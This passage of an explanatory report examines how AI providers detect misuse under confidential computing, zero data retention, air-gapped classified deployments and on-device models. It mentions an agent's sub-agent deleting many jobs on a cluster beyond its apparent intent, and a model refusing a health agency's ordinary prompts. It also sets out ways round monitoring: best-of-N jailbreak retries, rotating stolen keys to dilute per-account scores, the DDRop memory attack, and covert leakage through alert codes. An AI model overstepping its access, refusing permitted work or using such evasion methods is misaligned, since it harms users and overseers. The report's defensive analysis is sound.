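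Private Cloud Compute also gives up most of the account patterns that a paid service would normally keep. An outside company relays the requests and hides the device's network address, and the credentials that prove a request is legitimate don't identify the user. This is meant to stop an attacker who controls a few servers from steering a chosen person's requests to them. But it also means Apple can't easily link a series of suspicious requests to one person, even if it notices them. A provider whose customer is a bank has to keep more identifying information than this, at least for billing.

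### Anthropic's design and OpenAI's pilot

Anthropic's 2025 paper with Pattern Labs, an AI security company, describes a reference design and a list of threats rather than a running service. It assumes that an attacker may control every machine and network outside the TEE, and that the customer, the host and the model's owner don't trust one another. It says little about how staff would find and repair faults once nobody could look inside the TEE. Its advice on monitoring is mostly about how the keys that decrypt the weights are used.

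OpenAI has gone further towards releasing a product. On 25 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it was testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced the wider programme, Private Intelligence, in September and has given no date for general availability. OpenAI's business page lists Private Intelligence as a product for sensitive work. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026), the product page describes Private Inference as an alpha release that isolates customer data while the model runs, and no price has been published.

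As well as keeping cloud hosts out, OpenAI aims to keep users' data private "even from OpenAI", which its job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing* describes as the team's mission. Whether customers can verify this will depend on how much of the sealed software OpenAI lets them inspect.

Faisal also writes that prompts and responses stay encrypted during processing. That is true of main memory as the host sees it, but the processor has to decrypt the data to work on it. NVIDIA states that the H100 computes on unencrypted data in the H100's own memory, which NVIDIA considers safe from everyday physical attack tools. A flaw in the sealed software can therefore expose prompts even if the encryption works.

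### The cost in speed

Confidential inference is usually only a little slower than ordinary inference. The H100 computes at its normal speed in confidential mode and loses time mainly when data moves between the CPU and the GPU, since both ends have to encrypt and decrypt it. NVIDIA measured this link at about 4 gigabytes per second when it introduced the feature. At that speed, a prompt of 8,000 tokens, which is 32 kilobytes at four bytes per token, would cross in about 8 microseconds. Loading 70 gigabytes of weights would take at least 17 seconds, but the provider does that only when it starts the model.

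Hazy Research, a Stanford laboratory, built a complete encrypted chat between a user's device and a sealed GPU, and found that it added less than 1% latency for a large model with long inputs (*Mind the Trust Gap*, 2025). In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues found that throughput fell by 4% to 8% on the H100 GPU, with smaller losses as inputs and batches grew. When they ran models on sealed CPUs without a GPU, throughput fell by less than 10% and latency rose by less than 20%.

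These overheads are modest for a bank with secrets to protect. But the benchmarks measure healthy systems, so they leave out the extra hours engineers spend on faults they cannot inspect directly.

### What attestation leaves open

A valid attestation identifies the program the bank is connecting to, but that program may still contain a serious flaw. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes such a case from November. An attacker exploited SGLang, the open-source program that NEAR AI used to run models inside its TEEs, and ran code on one server. The attacker could then have seen requests, including confidential ones, as the server processed them. The attacker also reached other systems and downloaded the account details of about 100 users.

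Miller traces the break-in to a route for updating the model's weights that could run incoming data as code. NEAR AI had set no password on the route, and a flaw in its own proxy let outside requests through. An outside company, teemoon, had flagged the missing password when it reviewed the published software in August, but it missed the two flaws that made the open route exploitable. Published code and measurements gave outsiders a chance to find the problem, but someone still had to find all of it and get it fixed in time.

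A TEE also protects only the requests that go through it properly. In a separate test that Miller recounts, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and waited for someone to use them. OpenRouter, a service that distributes requests among providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala, which sells only TEE-based inference. An attacker had got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE, and the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. Customers can use Moore's method to reveal a leak without access to the provider's machines, but it can't show how the leak happened.

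Attackers can break the hardware's protection. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports an attack that uses a small circuit board, costing under $200 to build, placed between the processor and a memory module. The board makes the memory silently discard chosen writes, so the processor reads back old encrypted data. The processor accepts this data because it still decrypts correctly and these designs don't check that it is current. On Intel's TDX, the researchers read a sealed machine's memory and switched the machine into debug mode to copy the contents as plain text. They then restored the original state, leaving no visible trace on the victim's machine. They also falsified the measurement taken at startup, so a machine under the attacker's control could pass as a trusted one.

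The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access. Few thieves have both, but a dishonest cloud host does. DDRop therefore matters most when the attacker is the host, which the TEE is supposed to exclude, and the bank would have to trust the host's guards and contracts instead. The NVIDIA white paper lists protection against devices on memory buses as a goal, but the H100 relies on an Intel or AMD processor beside it to protect the main memory.

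Even on perfect hardware, attestation verifies which software is running, not how the model behaves. Suppose an instruction planted in a malicious repository leads the model to tell the bank's agent to copy out customer records. The measurement is still correct, the signature is still valid and the encryption still works. The bank may catch the command in its own log on the programmer's laptop, but the provider can catch it only if a monitor inside the sealed system examines the conversation and is allowed to report something. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* explains, for example, that Private Safety Processing gives the company an alert's category and severity without the customer's content.

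## Deleting prompts at once, and attacks that span many requests

A provider can also protect prompts by deleting them. Zero data retention (ZDR) does this without special hardware. But the provider then has to judge each request in isolation, because it has no earlier requests to compare it with. Some attacks consist of hundreds of requests, few of which look like an attack on their own.

### What the provider deletes and what it keeps

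Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines zero data retention (ZDR) as a promise not to store prompts or responses after Anthropic has answered. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar promise and adds that staff cannot review the content. The safeguards still run, and automated filters called classifiers can block a request immediately.

The provider still has its billing records, and Anthropic may keep a customer's usage statistics if the customer has switched on metrics in Claude Code. Some features also can't work without storage, so Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days, data from its code-execution service for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. Most of these features aren't blocked for ZDR customers, so a programmer at the bank could upload a folder of source code that the arrangement doesn't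 cover, perhaps without noticing.

The biggest exception to zero data retention (ZDR) is for suspicious content. Even under ZDR, Anthropic may keep prompts and responses for up to two years if its automated systems flag the session. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report.

Customers in regulated industries want ZDR because they have promised patients, account holders or supervisors who will hold the data. Deletion also keeps their data out of other people's lawsuits. In 2025 the New York Times, which was suing OpenAI, obtained a court order requiring the company to preserve user content it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI, the order affected most ChatGPT subscribers and ordinary API customers, but not customers with ZDR, because there was nothing to preserve. The programmer Simon Willison notes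 that the obligation ended that October, with some exceptions.

### Why a filter without memory loses to persistence

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a method called best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Suppose the filter is good, and each version has only a 0.5% chance of getting past it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n versions passes is

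P = 1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ.

With 500 versions, the attacker has about a 92% chance of getting an answer, even though the filter stops 199 of every 200. An operator that keeps count of each account's refusals can lower that chance. If it cuts an account off after 20 refusals, the attacker succeeds only if one of the first 20 versions passes, which has a probability of 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%.

Independence here means that the failure of one version doesn't change the odds for the next. Real variants share most of their wording, so they tend to get through or get caught together. In the extreme case, the filter misses every version of 0.5% of harmful requests and catches every version of the rest, so 500 attempts are no better than one. An attacker who learns from each refusal, however, improves the odds of later attempts. The 92% illustrates how quickly small chances add up, but a real filter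 could do much better or worse.

The cutoff requires a tally of refusals for each account, which a provider could keep under ZDR because it contains no prompts. Deciding what to count is the hard part. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its most capable widely available model at the time, it reported that the new safeguards triggered in just under 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. These safeguards hand the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. A bank with a thousand sessions a day could trigger them nearly 50 times a day, and under a strict limit of 20 it would lose its account within a day.

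To tell a frustrated programmer from someone running a best-of-N attack, the provider would want to know whether the blocked requests were versions of one another. A log of hashes can't show this, since changing one letter of a prompt produces an unrelated hash. The provider needs the text, or at least a summary that preserves its meaning and therefore reveals some of it. It also needs to recognise the same attacker on different accounts, because an attacker who makes 20 attempts on each of 25 accounts is back to 500 attempts and a 92% chance of success.

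Microsoft's July 2025 documentation for OpenAI's models on Azure describes a partial solution. The system scores a customer's usage by how often classifiers find harmful content and how severe it is, and repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score. A second model reviews a sample of the flagged prompts without storing them, and difficult cases may go to an employee. Some customers with highly sensitive data can opt out of human review. Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate, but gives no figures.

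### Weak evidence that adds up

An attacker who spreads requests across several conversations may never trigger the filter. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or which security tools can detect an intrusion in another. A security engineer at the bank might ask either question as part of their normal work.

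Bayes' rule shows how such evidence accumulates. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and a particular user sends requests that are each 1.5 times likelier to come from an attacker than from anyone else. After one request, the probability that this user is an attacker has risen from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5 in 10,000, and no sensible operator would act on that. After 20 requests, the combined likelihood ratio is

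1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300.

Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9,999 by 3,300 gives odds of about 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%. Three more such requests raise the probability past 50%. A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests starts from 1 in 10,000 every time, so its estimate never rises above 1.5 in 10,000.

This calculation also assumes, optimistically, that requests are independent, so that among attackers and among innocent users alike, one request doesn't make the next more likely. But someone a bank employs to test its systems by attacking them could send all 20 requests in an afternoon because they belong to the same assignment. The operator should then count them as little more than a single piece of evidence. Even if the assumption holds, three out of four users at the 25% mark are innocent, so somebody needs to look more closely before cancelling an account.

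Here too, the provider could delete the prompts and keep only a running score. But it would have to score each request before seeing the later ones. Houze's two questions are much more suspicious if they concern the same company, and the provider can't tell from two stored numbers whether they do. An attacker who knows about the score can also send many harmless requests to lower it.

### Operations that Anthropic pieced together

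In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group used Anthropic's model, Claude, to carry out attacks autonomously. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that every class of attacker the company has investigated since November 2025, including lone individuals, now works the same way.

One operation in the September report, which Anthropic labels GTG-10007, targeted roughly fifty organisations in education, retail, energy, finance, health care and government. The operators were Chinese speakers, and two were undergraduates. Some of their agents scouted foreign government networks while others looked for flaws in security products, wrote malware or collected documents. A lead agent divided tasks among many subagents, and the group saved its target lists and stolen passwords between sessions so the next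 session could continue from there. They took bulk student data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's production systems, and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

Many steps in such a campaign, like decompiling firmware or listing the machines on a network, are routine in legitimate security work. Investigators had to connect many sessions to count fifty targets and recognise the separate lines of work as one operation. This is good evidence that linked records help an investigation, but weaker evidence that linking them led to the first detection, since one careless request could have been enough for that.

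A thief who steals a bank's access key also gets the bank's ZDR, even if the bank itself is unlikely to run an espionage campaign. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against political parties and media. The hacktivist's software rotated among the keys, so that its traffic blended in with the owners' traffic.

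Rotating between keys defeats any score the provider keeps for each key. If the attacker spreads 20 weakly suspicious requests over five keys, each key gets four, with a combined likelihood ratio of about 5, and the probability for each key is only 0.05%. To combine the evidence, the provider has to notice that five customers' requests belong to one project.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's document, reports that attackers have used customers' compromised accounts and keys against those customers' own systems, data or staff. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. The bank might therefore benefit from prompt retention that it would otherwise refuse.

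Stored text also lets an operator search past traffic with better tools. For eleven months up to April 2026, Anthropic did not apply the classifiers that block dangerous biology questions to traffic from outside firms that rate its models' answers. The setting that turned off the blocking also stopped the logging of what the classifiers would have flagged. The gap covered about 133 million exchanges. Because Anthropic had kept transcripts, it could run a newer model over them afterwards. Leaving aside authorised attack tests, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them.

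In another incident in the same risk report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of its sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic wasn't logging that employee's AI use. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but, as ai.rud.is points out, it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

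On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of trusted organisations. It also stopped offering ordinary ZDR for models of this class and said it would require 30-day retention of all traffic, including requests that reached the models through a cloud host. Anthropic said it would use the data only for safety work and wouldn't train new models on it. Consumer plans didn't change, since Anthropic already kept their conversations.

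The stated reasons were to catch new jailbreaks and attacks that span many requests, and to reduce false alarms. Anthropic conceded at the launch that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. It wants the remaining ones to take enough time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Slowing an attacker down only helps if somebody can connect the failed attempts in the meantime, so this strategy depends on keeping some record of them.

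By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a member of a small approved group can open it, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Eligible customers can also add their own encryption keys. These controls are aimed mainly at curious or careless employees. An outside attacker who broke in could still find a month of prompts, whereas zero data retention (ZDR) would have left almost none.

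The September cases support the rule only indirectly. The attackers in the cyber cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule doesn't cover. The cases show what investigators can do with stored records, but not how many attackers were using ZDR accounts. A 30-day window would cover all of the three-week key theft. In a longer campaign, the earliest requests would be deleted while the attacker was still at work, unless something had flagged them.

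Customers objected at once. Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention* (2026), citing The Verge, reported on 10 June that Microsoft was restricting its own staff's use of the model. Customers of Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for selling access to models from many providers, complained the loudest. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) explains that prompts to earlier models had stayed inside AWS and many companies' legal departments had approved Bedrock on that basis, whereas Fable 5 prompts and responses went to Anthropic.

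This caused legal problems as well as annoyance. A US health-care organisation needs a contract called a business associate agreement with a company that handles patient data for it. Bedrock's customers had one with AWS, but it wasn't clear they could get one with Anthropic for this arrangement. European companies worried that US authorities could demand the stored data. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, objected that AWS had given up its role as a neutral party between customers and model providers.

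Farris also found that AWS recorded changes to the new retention setting under a different service name from the rest of Bedrock, so a customer's existing Bedrock alarms would not have gone off if an employee switched on data sharing. AWS did offer a way to forbid sharing across a whole organisation, but mentioned it only in a subsection of the documentation.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that a US government export directive forced Fable 5 offline within three days of its release. Anthropic later restored both models and kept the retention rule.

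In its risk report of 14 August, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular with customers used to zero data retention (ZDR). In a passage that Axios quotes, it also acknowledged "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. Companies seldom volunteer that a policy may lose them customers, so this is some evidence that Anthropic thought retention was necessary. Five days later OpenAI, its main competitor, announced that it would keep offering ZDR for its most advanced models and look for patterns across requests with Private Safety Processing. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* observes that the two companies describe the same problem and differ only over the remedy. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that by 2 September Anthropic was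 retreating from its requirement for enterprise customers with a scheme of its own, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

### Keeping everything, or only what a filter flags

Bedrock applies different rules to different providers' models. The table shows the rules as of 4 November 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

| Model on Bedrock | What AWS keeps, for up to 30 days | Who can avoid this |
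|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models, apart from four open-weight ones | Only traffic that a classifier has flagged | Eligible customers who request full ZDR |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic | Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, until 31 December 2026 |

AWS now stores and processes this data itself and doesn't share it with the model's provider, which removes the main complaint from June. AWS staff may review Claude traffic that a classifier has flagged. If a customer sets an account to zero retention, AWS blocks its requests to any model that requires retention. Nothing has changed for Claude models older than Fable 5.

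Keeping only flagged traffic avoids storing most customers' prompts, but how much evidence it preserves depends on the attack. If the best-of-N attacker sends 500 versions of a prompt and the classifier flags every version it stops, AWS would keep about 497 failed attempts, more than enough to recognise the attack. It would delete the two or three versions that got through, which are the ones an investigator most needs to read. AWS might keep nothing from the patient attacker, whose requests are each only slightly suspicious. Keeping all traffic preserves the evidence in both cases, but it also means storing a month of harmless prompts from everyone else.

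Leaving the data with AWS also makes detection harder. An attacker with stolen keys for Bedrock, Google's cloud and Anthropic's own service leaves three separate request histories. Under the June arrangement, Anthropic would have received the Bedrock prompts and could have compared them with those sent to it directly. Now AWS and Anthropic would each see only part of the campaign, and neither could connect the parts unless they shared information.

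### European duties to log and to minimise

European law requires some companies to keep logs of their AI systems, and all companies to limit the personal data they hold. Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The system's provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A coding agent is not normally high-risk, but a system that assesses people's creditworthiness generally is, so a bank may well have both. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for such high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses like credit scoring.

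Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose and forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. It sets no fixed time limit, and the regulation's preamble lists network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data. A 30-day store of prompts is therefore not unlawful in itself. But the bank would have to explain why the provider needs every prompt, including those that mention the bank's customers. It would also have to update its contracts and its records of who processes the data. The Next Web calls retention by the provider "awkward to sign off" under the GDPR.

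These duties conflict less than they seem to. The AI Act requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems it doesn't require the full text of every prompt. For a credit decision, the bank could log the time, the model version, the score and the employee who reviewed it, and leave out the applicant's letter. Because each party is responsible only for the logs it controls, the provider can delete its copy while the bank keeps its own. Likewise, 30 days of prompts stored by Anthropic or AWS don't count toward the bank's duty to keep its own logs for six months.

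## Air-gapped deployments and one-way reporting

Even under zero data retention, the provider receives each prompt and can check it before deleting it. If the customer runs the model on an isolated network, the prompts may never reach the provider. The strictest form of isolation is an air gap, where no cable or radio link connects the network to any other. Data then gets in or out only if somebody carries it, for example on a disk.

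An air gap stops many attacks. A thief with a copied access key can't use it from another computer, because there is no route to the model. An intruder who smuggles in a malicious program can't easily send it instructions or collect what it finds. But the air gap also closes these routes to the provider and the customer, who would normally use them to exchange alerts and updates. Weaker forms of isolation keep some of these routes open.

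| Form | What the network connects to | How a report gets out | How a fix gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Nothing | Somebody carries out a disk | Somebody carries in a disk |
| Scheduled connection | An update server, at set times | In a batch, at the next connection | The same way |
| Classified cloud | Other networks cleared for the same secrets, but not the internet | Through a guarded transfer point, if the rules allow it | Through a transfer point, after security tests |
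| Private network | The organisation's own sites and a few approved services | Over an approved connection | Over an approved connection |

### What no longer gets out or in

Suppose a government agency runs a coding model on an air-gapped network, and a classifier there flags an employee's attempt to write malware. The alert goes to the agency's own security staff, and the provider never hears of it. The provider also receives no usage counts or crash reports, so it learns of a fault only if the agency describes it.

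The agency's staff may be able to see every prompt, reply, tool call and login, since these are all on their own machines, but they lack the provider's detection tools and its view across customers. A provider can compare a suspicious prompt with traffic from thousands of organisations and recognise a jailbreak it has already seen elsewhere. The agency can compare the prompt only with its own traffic, so the same jailbreak may be new to it. Even a good classifier is harder to use alone. If it gives a prompt a risk score of 0.8, the provider may know from long experience how often such a score means real misuse, while the agency may have only a handful of past cases to judge by.

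The safeguards inside the network also go stale. When the provider discovers a new jailbreak, it can update the classifier for its online customers, but the isolated copy will go on missing it until somebody brings in a new version. If deliveries arrive every T days and the agency then tests each one for t days, a fix that becomes ready at a random moment takes on average

T/2 + t

days to come into use. With quarterly deliveries and a month of testing, that is about 75 days, and an unlucky fix that just misses a delivery takes 120. The agency could shorten the tests, but they are its main protection against a faulty or malicious update.

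Certificate revocations face a similar delay. Software makers sign their programs with a secret key so that computers can check where a program came from. If someone steals that key, the authority that certified it can revoke the certificate, but a machine on an isolated network keeps accepting the certificate until someone carries in the updated revocation list.

An outdated classifier does less harm here than it would online, because a stranger who reads about a jailbreak can't try it. The agency still has to worry about its own employees and about outside documents containing instructions planted for the model.

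### Support by disk

Google Distributed Cloud, which can run Gemini models, comes in an air-gapped version. Azure Stack Hub, a version of Microsoft's cloud that customers run in their own buildings, can also work without a connection. According to Microsoft's documentation, disconnected customers pay an annual fee based on the number of processor cores, because Microsoft can't meter their use. To install an update, an administrator downloads the package on a connected computer, carries it to the isolated system and imports it. When something breaks, the administrator saves the diagnostic logs to a shared folder inside the network and then has to get them to Microsoft's support staff separately.

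This works for a fault that doesn't change while people investigate it, but it is too slow for an attack that is still under way. If the support engineer needs one more log, somebody has to make another trip, and at a secret site somebody may also have to read through the file before it leaves.

### Claude inside the Pentagon's networks

The best public evidence of what an AI provider can see inside a classified network comes from litigation between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Early in 2026, the Department demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department then declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued in two courts. A central question was whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude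 after delivering it.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner*, filed in April 2026, says that once the Department has deployed a model, Anthropic has no access to it and cannot see how anyone uses it. According to the brief, Anthropic has no "back door or remote kill switch" and can't operate or read any classifiers or other monitoring systems that run alongside the model. It can influence the model's behaviour only before deployment.

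Anthropic had an interest in saying this, since the Department was accusing it of being a potential saboteur, but the Department didn't contest most of it in California. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats as undisputed that Anthropic cannot view the Department's prompts and cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The usage policy is a contract that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

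According to the order, the commercial version of Claude has monitoring that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a more limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores, so they are useful only if someone at the Department or one of its contractors reads them and knows what to do about a high one.

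Anthropic also can't patch a deployed model the way a software company patches a program. It has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Department and the cloud companies that host Claude then test the new model, partly by giving it prompts that imitate real work and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests and only responds to the Department's feedback.

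A provider that can't monitor a deployment depends on complaints to learn about problems. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners to fix it. Somebody will probably report a model that refuses too much, because the refusals annoy users, but users have less reason to report a model that helps them with something it should have refused.

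### The government's position

The Department's first argument was that Anthropic might interfere during a war. In a memorandum of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during operations, and that the Department would be running a black box controlled by a hostile party. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic's leadership was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

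In his next declaration, a week later, Michael discussed only the risk from model updates. The Department's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version, and that real-time access was not the Department's true concern. The California court counted this shift against the Department. In the parallel case in Washington, however, Michael filed another declaration listing ways Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery. Anthropic replied that its engineers with security clearance would get access only from the Department and would work under the Department's supervision.

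The later argument is stronger. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that a government lawyer said at a hearing in May that Anthropic could embed restrictions in the software "that the government isn't aware of". Isolation does not protect against this, because the Department itself brings in the new model. It can log everything the model does, but a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances may not show up in tests. The California court agreed that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected, but it saw nothing special about Anthropic in this respect and no evidence that the company would do so. It ruled for Anthropic on 27 August.

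A month later the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Department under a different, broader law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority responded to the missing kill switch by reasoning that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Department can't go on using AI "trapped in amber". The judges also held that the law doesn't require a bad motive. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes their finding that the Department "reasonably feared" a change to Claude's design that would stop it from performing national security functions. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers only deceptive acts and that Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear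 the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The phrase about amber fits the problem of stale safeguards. If the Department kept a model it had tested thoroughly and refused all new ones, no later change by Anthropic could affect it, but it would be stuck with that model's known weaknesses while everyone else switched to newer models. If it accepts new versions, it has to trust Anthropic or get better at testing.

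A provider has far more power over a model on its own servers than over one in an air-gapped network. The export directive that forced Fable 5 offline in June applied only to foreign nationals. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) recounts that Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. Anthropic couldn't have switched off a copy inside a classified network, even if that copy had turned out to be dangerous.

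### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department on 27 February, the day Anthropic let its deadline pass. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a classified deployment in which OpenAI keeps some oversight. The models run only in the cloud, along with safety systems that OpenAI operates and controls. OpenAI says this will let it independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines, including by "running and updating classifiers". Security-cleared OpenAI engineers and safety researchers will also be involved.

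Under this agreement, OpenAI won't put its models on edge devices, meaning hardware in the field such as drones. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need to run models on such devices. The rule also keeps the models off machines where OpenAI's classifiers might be out of reach. The security policy for OpenAI's programme for other countries similarly warns that some advanced models may carry risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments".

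If the arrangement works as OpenAI describes, a provider can still partly monitor a classified deployment, provided the customer agrees. The only evidence is OpenAI's account of its own contract, published while it was comparing itself favourably with a rival. OpenAI hasn't explained how an updated classifier gets into the classified cloud, how long that takes, or who receives the alerts. Staff with clearance could read an alert inside the network, but they couldn't freely discuss it with colleagues who investigate misuse by other customers, so the provider would still have an incomplete picture of misuse across its customers.

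A provider that can update a blocking classifier can also stop the customer's work. The Department said it feared a similar power from Anthropic, yet it seems to have accepted it from OpenAI. The Department apparently cared more about whom it trusted, and on what contract terms, than about technical access.

### A link that carries data one way

An operator who wants reports from an isolated network, but no commands going in, can install a data diode. This is a hardware link that can physically carry data in only one direction. A common design uses light:

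1. A computer inside the network collects log entries from the other machines. It confirms each one, so ordinary logging software works as usual.
2. It divides the entries into packets and gives each packet a sequence number and a checksum, a short value that reveals accidental damage.
3. A transmitter turns the packets into pulses of light and sends them down a single optical fibre. It has a light source but no detector.
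4. A receiver outside has a detector but no light source. It turns the pulses back into packets.
5. A second computer checks the packets, reassembles the entries and passes them to the monitoring system.

A firewall can also block incoming traffic, but an attacker who takes over its software can change its rules. Changing the settings on a one-way optical link can't let traffic in, because the detector at the receiving end can't emit light.

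The same property means that the receiver can't confirm that anything arrived. If the receiver breaks on a Friday evening, the sender will keep transmitting all weekend because it can't detect the failure. Most internet traffic uses a protocol that requires replies even to open a connection, so the diode needs a computer at each end to handle those exchanges locally.

The receiver can detect some of these losses from sequence numbers. If packets 4,101, 4,102 and 4,105 arrive, two are missing, but the receiver cannot request them again. The sender can instead transmit everything twice. If one packet in 1,000 is lost at random, only about one in a million will be lost both times. An outage can still destroy both copies, so it helps to send the second some time after the first.

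The receiver notices a missing packet only when a later one arrives. If nothing follows packet 4,105, there may be nothing to report, or somebody may have cut the fibre. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, an empty message that the sender transmits every minute or so. When the heartbeat stops, somebody outside has to telephone somebody inside. An intruder who controls the sending computer can evade these checks by leaving out incriminating entries and numbering the rest consecutively. Hash-chained logs, which link each entry to the one before it, make later tampering detectable but can't restore an event that nobody recorded.

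### Secrets in the outgoing logs

An outward-pointing diode blocks incoming commands, but it doesn't stop secrets from leaking out. If the log contains prompts, file names or error messages, anyone who can read it outside sees them. The operator can restrict the reports to a few fixed fields, such as a category and a severity.

Even fixed fields can leak data. Suppose each alert carries one of 16 codes, and an intruder inside the network can trigger alerts at will. Each choice of code conveys log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so 10,000 alerts a day would carry 40,000 bits, enough for about 156 encryption keys of 256 bits each. The intruder would need an accomplice outside the network who can read the alerts. A limit of 100 alerts a day would cut the leak to 400 bits, which is still more than one key a day. The limit could also delay genuine alerts during an attack.

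The direction of a data diode depends on which threat its owner is most worried about. Power station operators mainly worry about commands from outside, so they point the diode outward, which lets engineers monitor the turbines remotely. Operators of classified networks mainly worry about leaks, so their diodes usually point inward. An inward diode could deliver new classifiers and lists of revoked certificates every day, which would largely keep safeguards up to date if testing kept pace, but the provider would still receive no data from the network. Installing one diode in each direction would help with both problems, but it would also create a two-way connection that an attacker might use, so the operator would need to inspect what passes through each.

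### Stuxnet

An isolated network still needs internal monitoring. Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, and the malware most likely crossed the gap on infected USB drives. Some of its components carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies.

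Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges while it played back recordings of normal readings to the plant's operators. An outward diode would have transmitted the false readings with no gaps in the sequence numbers. The operators would have needed a measurement that didn't pass through the infected controllers, such as one from a separate vibration sensor, to catch the sabotage. For an AI agent on an isolated network, a file server's log of which files the agent opened could provide a similar independent check, as long as the agent can't write to that log.

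## Models on users' devices and the limits of aggregate reports

A model that runs on a user's phone or laptop is cut off from its provider, much like one on an air-gapped network. But there are usually no security staff to read the logs, and often the only person who could report misuse is the person responsible for it. Prompts never reach a server, so a thief can't steal them from one, but the provider also can't block a request, count an account's refusals or notice that a customer has started behaving oddly.

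When a model runs on a user's device, its safety filters still run, but on hardware the user controls. Nobody counts refusals there, so a best-of-N attacker, who retries variations of a prompt until one works, can keep trying for hours. A phone's locked operating system makes the filter hard to remove, but someone who downloads an open-weight model to a laptop can leave it out.

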